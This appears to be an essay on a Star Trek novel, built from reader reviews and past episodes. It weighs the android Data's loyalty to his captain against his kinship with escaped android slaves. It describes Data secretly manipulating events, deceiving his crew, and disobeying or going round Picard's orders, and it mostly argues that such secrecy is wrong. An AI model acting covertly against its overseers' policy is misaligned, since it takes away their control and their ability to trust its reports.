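Data's plan then spares Picard the choice, which may be part of what the ThriftBooks customer meant by calling the ending too pat. As far as the reviews show, Picard never has to decide whether the Prime Directive protects slave owners, or risk his ship over the answer, so to that extent the novel avoids its dilemma. But if Data, as one of Picard's officers, manipulates events so that the androids survive, as Cade says he does, Starfleet has still interfered in the dispute, even without using force.

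## Data's loyalties

The dispute is harder on Data than on anyone else aboard the *Enterprise*, because he is both the ship's second officer and an android. He has a reason to help the androids simply because they are like him, but his oath gives him a reason to obey Picard, who is trying to stay out of the fight. His own moral judgement could support either course, depending on who is in the right and how many people might die if he acted on it.

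Kinship is the weakest of these claims, at least at the start. A human scientist, Noonian Soong, built Data, and the Vemlans built the escaped androids, so they have no maker, home or history in common. Data's experience of android relatives is also discouraging. In the 1988 episode "Datalore", the crew find Lore, an android Soong built before Data, and Lore tries to feed them to a creature that lives on other life forms. Data fights Lore until Wesley Crusher, the doctor's teenage son, can beam Lore into space.

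Data and the escaped androids both risk being treated as property under the law. If an android belongs to whoever builds it, Data once belonged to Soong. The hearing in "The Measure of a Man" decided only that he did not belong to Starfleet. He would have reason to oppose the Vemlans' claim to the androids even if he disliked everyone on the *Freedom*.

One test of whether Data acts from kinship or conscience is whether he would do as much for biological slaves. On television he probably would, since in "Pen Pals" (1989) he breaks the Prime Directive for a child who is not an android and whom he has never met. He answers her radio call from a planet that is breaking up and keeps talking to her for weeks. Picard orders him to stop, then relents when he hears her frightened voice.

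### Android culture and Lal

According to Cade, Data identifies with the androids immediately. Cade welcomes his interest in an android culture, arguing that *Star Trek* serves diversity better when characters are true to what they are than when they try to fit someone else's norms. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, by Grech and two co-writers, similarly calls the television Data's desire to become human "arguably unwarranted", since he is already physically and mentally superior to humans.

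A shared culture would also make kinship a stronger claim on Data's loyalty. He cannot choose what he is made of, but if he chose to help others like him build a way of life, he would owe them something as a partner. The reviews barely describe that way of life. A ThriftBooks customer liked the novel's idea of librarians as important people but didn't say whether the librarians are androids or Vemlans. Even the name Spartacans comes from human history, so the androids have not made a completely fresh start.

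Data had tried something of the kind before. In "The Offspring", broadcast in March 1990, he builds a daughter, Lal, without telling Picard. When Picard objects, Data replies that he has not noticed anyone else aboard consulting the captain about having children. He explains that he has been the last of his kind and that nothing of him would remain if he were destroyed. But he raises Lal to imitate humans rather than to be an android in her own way. She chooses to look like a young human woman, and he sends her to the ship's school and then to work in Guinan's bar. When she asks why they should imitate humans if they can never feel emotions, he says the effort is worthwhile even if they never reach the goal.

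Starfleet sends Admiral Haftel to take Lal to a research station. Data, her father, argues that she should stay with him, and Haftel orders him to hand her over. Picard countermands the order before Data can obey or refuse. Lal, who was not supposed to be capable of fear, becomes frightened of being taken away, and her brain begins to fail. Haftel tries to help Data save her, but she dies, and Data copies her memories into his own mind.

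The *Freedom* therefore offers Data what he lost with Lal, other androids who might outlive him. It also puts him in a position that "The Offspring" avoided. In that episode Picard intervened, so Data never had to choose between his daughter and a direct order, and viewers never learned what he would have done. Stjohn recommends the novel as a case study of Data after the hearing and Lal, and on this point it does build on both.

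### Maran's rebuke

Only one reviewer mentions Maran's scolding of Data. Cheryl, a Goodreads user who considers Data the true hero of the novel, calls it "advice/dressing down" and does not say what provoked it. Since she calls it advice, it presumably contained more than abuse. Maran may accuse Data of deserting his own kind, which would fit a story about divided loyalty, but this is a guess.

Cheryl also lists questions that the novel raises, including how killing affects the person who kills and how politeness affects someone who makes a habit of it. These two apply particularly well to Data. Aristotle thought that people become just or brave by repeatedly doing just or brave things. If the same is true of androids, Data's courtesy could become part of his character even if it began as a program. The androids of the *Freedom* were servants before they were soldiers, so they have had long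 practice at both politeness and killing.

### Why Data does not join the androids

Tigard had good reason to expect that Data would join the androids. One Starfleet officer had tried to dismantle Data and another had tried to take his child, while the androids could offer him the company of equals.

His friends were all on the other side, though. Data had known Picard and La Forge for years, but he had known the androids for only a few days, and they had begun by hiding what they were. If Data knew that Jared was ready to kill everyone aboard the *Enterprise*, that would also have given him an excellent reason to stay. By joining Jared's crew, he would have been helping to threaten people who had done the androids no harm. Data could also do more for the androids from inside Starfleet, since one more fugitive on the *Freedom* would hardly have helped against a fleet.

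The television writers later showed what it might take to turn Data against his crewmates. In "Descent" (1993), as *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* recounts, Lore disables Data's ethical subroutines, the programs that let him judge right from wrong, and feeds him only negative emotions. Data performs dangerous experiments on La Forge only after these changes, so being Lore's brother was not enough to make him do it.

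Tigard's surprise is compatible with Cade's account of Data's "deliberate manipulations." Tigard is right that Data does not defect, since he declines to become one of the Spartacans. But he still works to keep them alive, so he is not neutral, as Cade recognizes.

### The visit to the simulated Spartacus

When Data takes a Vemlan to the holodeck to meet Spartacus, he is most likely trying to persuade the Vemlan. Someone who would not listen to an escaped android might listen to a human slave, especially one Data's own society remembers as a hero.

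Holly writes that near the end of the novel, the gladiator Spartacus has an outburst about serving under a woman. Holly calls it a "misogynistic twinge" and found it odd enough to be one reason for rating the book only three stars. Cade accepts that Spartacus is a product of his time, but thinks someone should have answered him.

Cade found Data's insult unnecessary to the plot, which suggests that it wasn't part of a plan to divide the fleet. Data may still have had that aim when he told one of Alkirg's subordinates that he was little better than a slave himself. If so, Data appealed to one prejudice to weaken another.

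The comparison is also wrong. An officer who takes orders from a woman has a rank and pay, and presumably may resign, whereas Alkirg's people had androids killed for fun. Mancour lets Spartacus confuse the two, which makes slavery sound like a blow to male pride. The history did not require this. Nobody knows what the real Spartacus thought about serving under women, and Plutarch says that he escaped with his wife, a prophetess. Cade and Holly are right, and Mancour could have answered their objection by giving Data one more sentence.

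### Data's plan

Solitudes, the Goodreads reader who praises Data's plan most warmly, does not give away the ending, and neither do the other reviewers. Cade's word "manipulations" implies that Data gets people to do things they would not have done if he had just asked, though not necessarily that he lies. The Vemlans are the obvious targets because they have the fleet. Data may have had to manage Jared as well, since a peace would not have lasted long if Jared had attacked the *Enterprise*.

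It is equally unclear whether Picard knows, but some hints suggest that he does. Stjohn writes that Picard's actions late in the book felt like the original *Star Trek* of the 1960s, whose Captain Kirk was much readier to bend the rules. Holly calls the novel "more of a Picard/Data story" than a story about Data alone. The officers are cheerful in the last scene, which would be strange if Data were about to face a court martial. Picard probably approved of the plan, at least once it had worked, but none of this shows that he knew about it in advance.

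Whether Picard knew matters because Data was risking the war that *This Week at the Library* mentions. Data could reasonably risk his own life for the androids, but he had no right to risk the lives of a thousand people on the *Enterprise*, many of them children, without telling the captain responsible for them.

If Data acted alone, his best defence comes from "Redemption II", a September 1991 episode. While commanding another ship, Data disobeys Picard's order to rejoin the fleet because he has found a way to expose hidden enemy vessels. It works, and he reports himself for punishment, saying that the ends cannot justify the means. Picard agrees but tells him that Starfleet does not want officers who obey blindly. This defence is limited because Data disobeyed openly, over a tactical matter, in pursuit of Picard's own aim. A secret plan to save the androids would have replaced Picard's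 policy with Data's.

If Picard approved in advance, Data kept his oath, but Picard's conduct becomes harder to defend. He is supposed to be mediating, and the Vemlans are entitled to assume that a mediator is not secretly working for the other side. But Americans who hid runaway slaves lied to the slave catchers, and hardly anyone blames them now. The Vemlans want to execute people they have no right to own, so they have little claim to the truth about where those people are going. Picard would have done better to stop calling himself neutral before he let Data begin.

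Data can therefore be loyal to both the androids and his crew, as long as he tells Picard what he means to do. He owes the androids help against slavery, but he does not have to obey them or take part in Jared's violence. He owes his crew a say, through their captain, in the risks he takes with their lives. He cannot also give the Vemlans what they want, but he does not betray them by refusing.

Data had already pushed people into saving themselves in the television episode "The Ensigns of Command" (1989). He has to persuade human colonists to leave a planet before the Sheliak, aliens with a treaty right to it, wipe them out. When persuasion fails, as DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap describes, he modifies a hand phaser, stuns several colonists and attacks the aqueduct that supplies their water. He treats them roughly, but he does it to make them see a real danger. If one android can do so much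 damage, they can imagine what the Sheliak would do from orbit.

### "The Most Toys" and the complaint of naivety

"The Most Toys", first broadcast in May 1990, is better evidence that Data could deceive his own crew. A trader named Kivas Fajo kidnaps him for a collection of unique objects and fakes his death. Data protests, then refuses to sit in the chair where Fajo wants to display him. When Fajo invites a rival collector to admire him, Data stands as still as a mannequin. He sits only when Fajo threatens to kill his own assistant, Varia.

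Varia then helps Data try to escape, and Fajo kills her with a disruptor, a weapon that causes an agonising death. Data aims another disruptor at Fajo. The *Enterprise* beams Data away at that moment, and the transporter operator notices that the weapon is firing. Asked about it, Data says that perhaps something happened during transport. DeCandido's recap reports that the scriptwriter, Shari Goodhartz, and Data's actor, Brent Spiner, believed Data intended to kill Fajo. The producers apparently insisted on the evasive line.

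Viewers still argue about whether Data had to fire. In the comments on the recap, Christopher L. Bennett objects that Data could have shot the force field generator on Fajo's belt and then overpowered him. Randy McDonald replies that a disruptor's effect spreads through the whole body from the point of impact, so even a grazing shot might have killed Fajo. McDonald's point is good, since Varia died that way. Another commenter asks why Data did not say so if he thought he was right to shoot.

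"The Most Toys" is the television episode closest to Mancour's plot. A man claimed to own Data, who decided to kill him when peaceful resistance failed. Data should have understood the Vemlan androids' revolt better than anyone else on the ship. But he aimed only at his captor, whereas the androids went to war with a whole society. He also misled his colleagues about the shot, so scheming on the androids' behalf is not out of character for him.

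Kukwa's complaint of naivety is therefore surprising. Kukwa mainly objects that Data seems unsure of himself, even though he and the crew were comfortable with what he was by the end of the fourth season, in 1991. Data had also become a capable liar by then. In "Clues", from early 1991, he deceives the entire crew to protect them, following an order from Picard that Picard no longer remembers.

Some uncertainty would be natural in an android who had just met a shipload of others after years of being almost the only one. One ThriftBooks customer even thinks the point of the story is that Data "learns just how alive he really is". But Data had already defended his own standing at a hearing and Lal's against an admiral, so he should not have needed to learn this from the beginning. Kukwa is probably right about how Data talks, but wrong if the complaint extends to what he does, because a naive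 officer could hardly have outmanoeuvred a war fleet.

The unevenness may exist because Mancour wrote parts of the story years earlier and never revised them. Some of the characterisation read that way to Reesha, another Goodreads reviewer, and the cover painting's date of 1990 suggests that the book was under way well before the fourth season ended.
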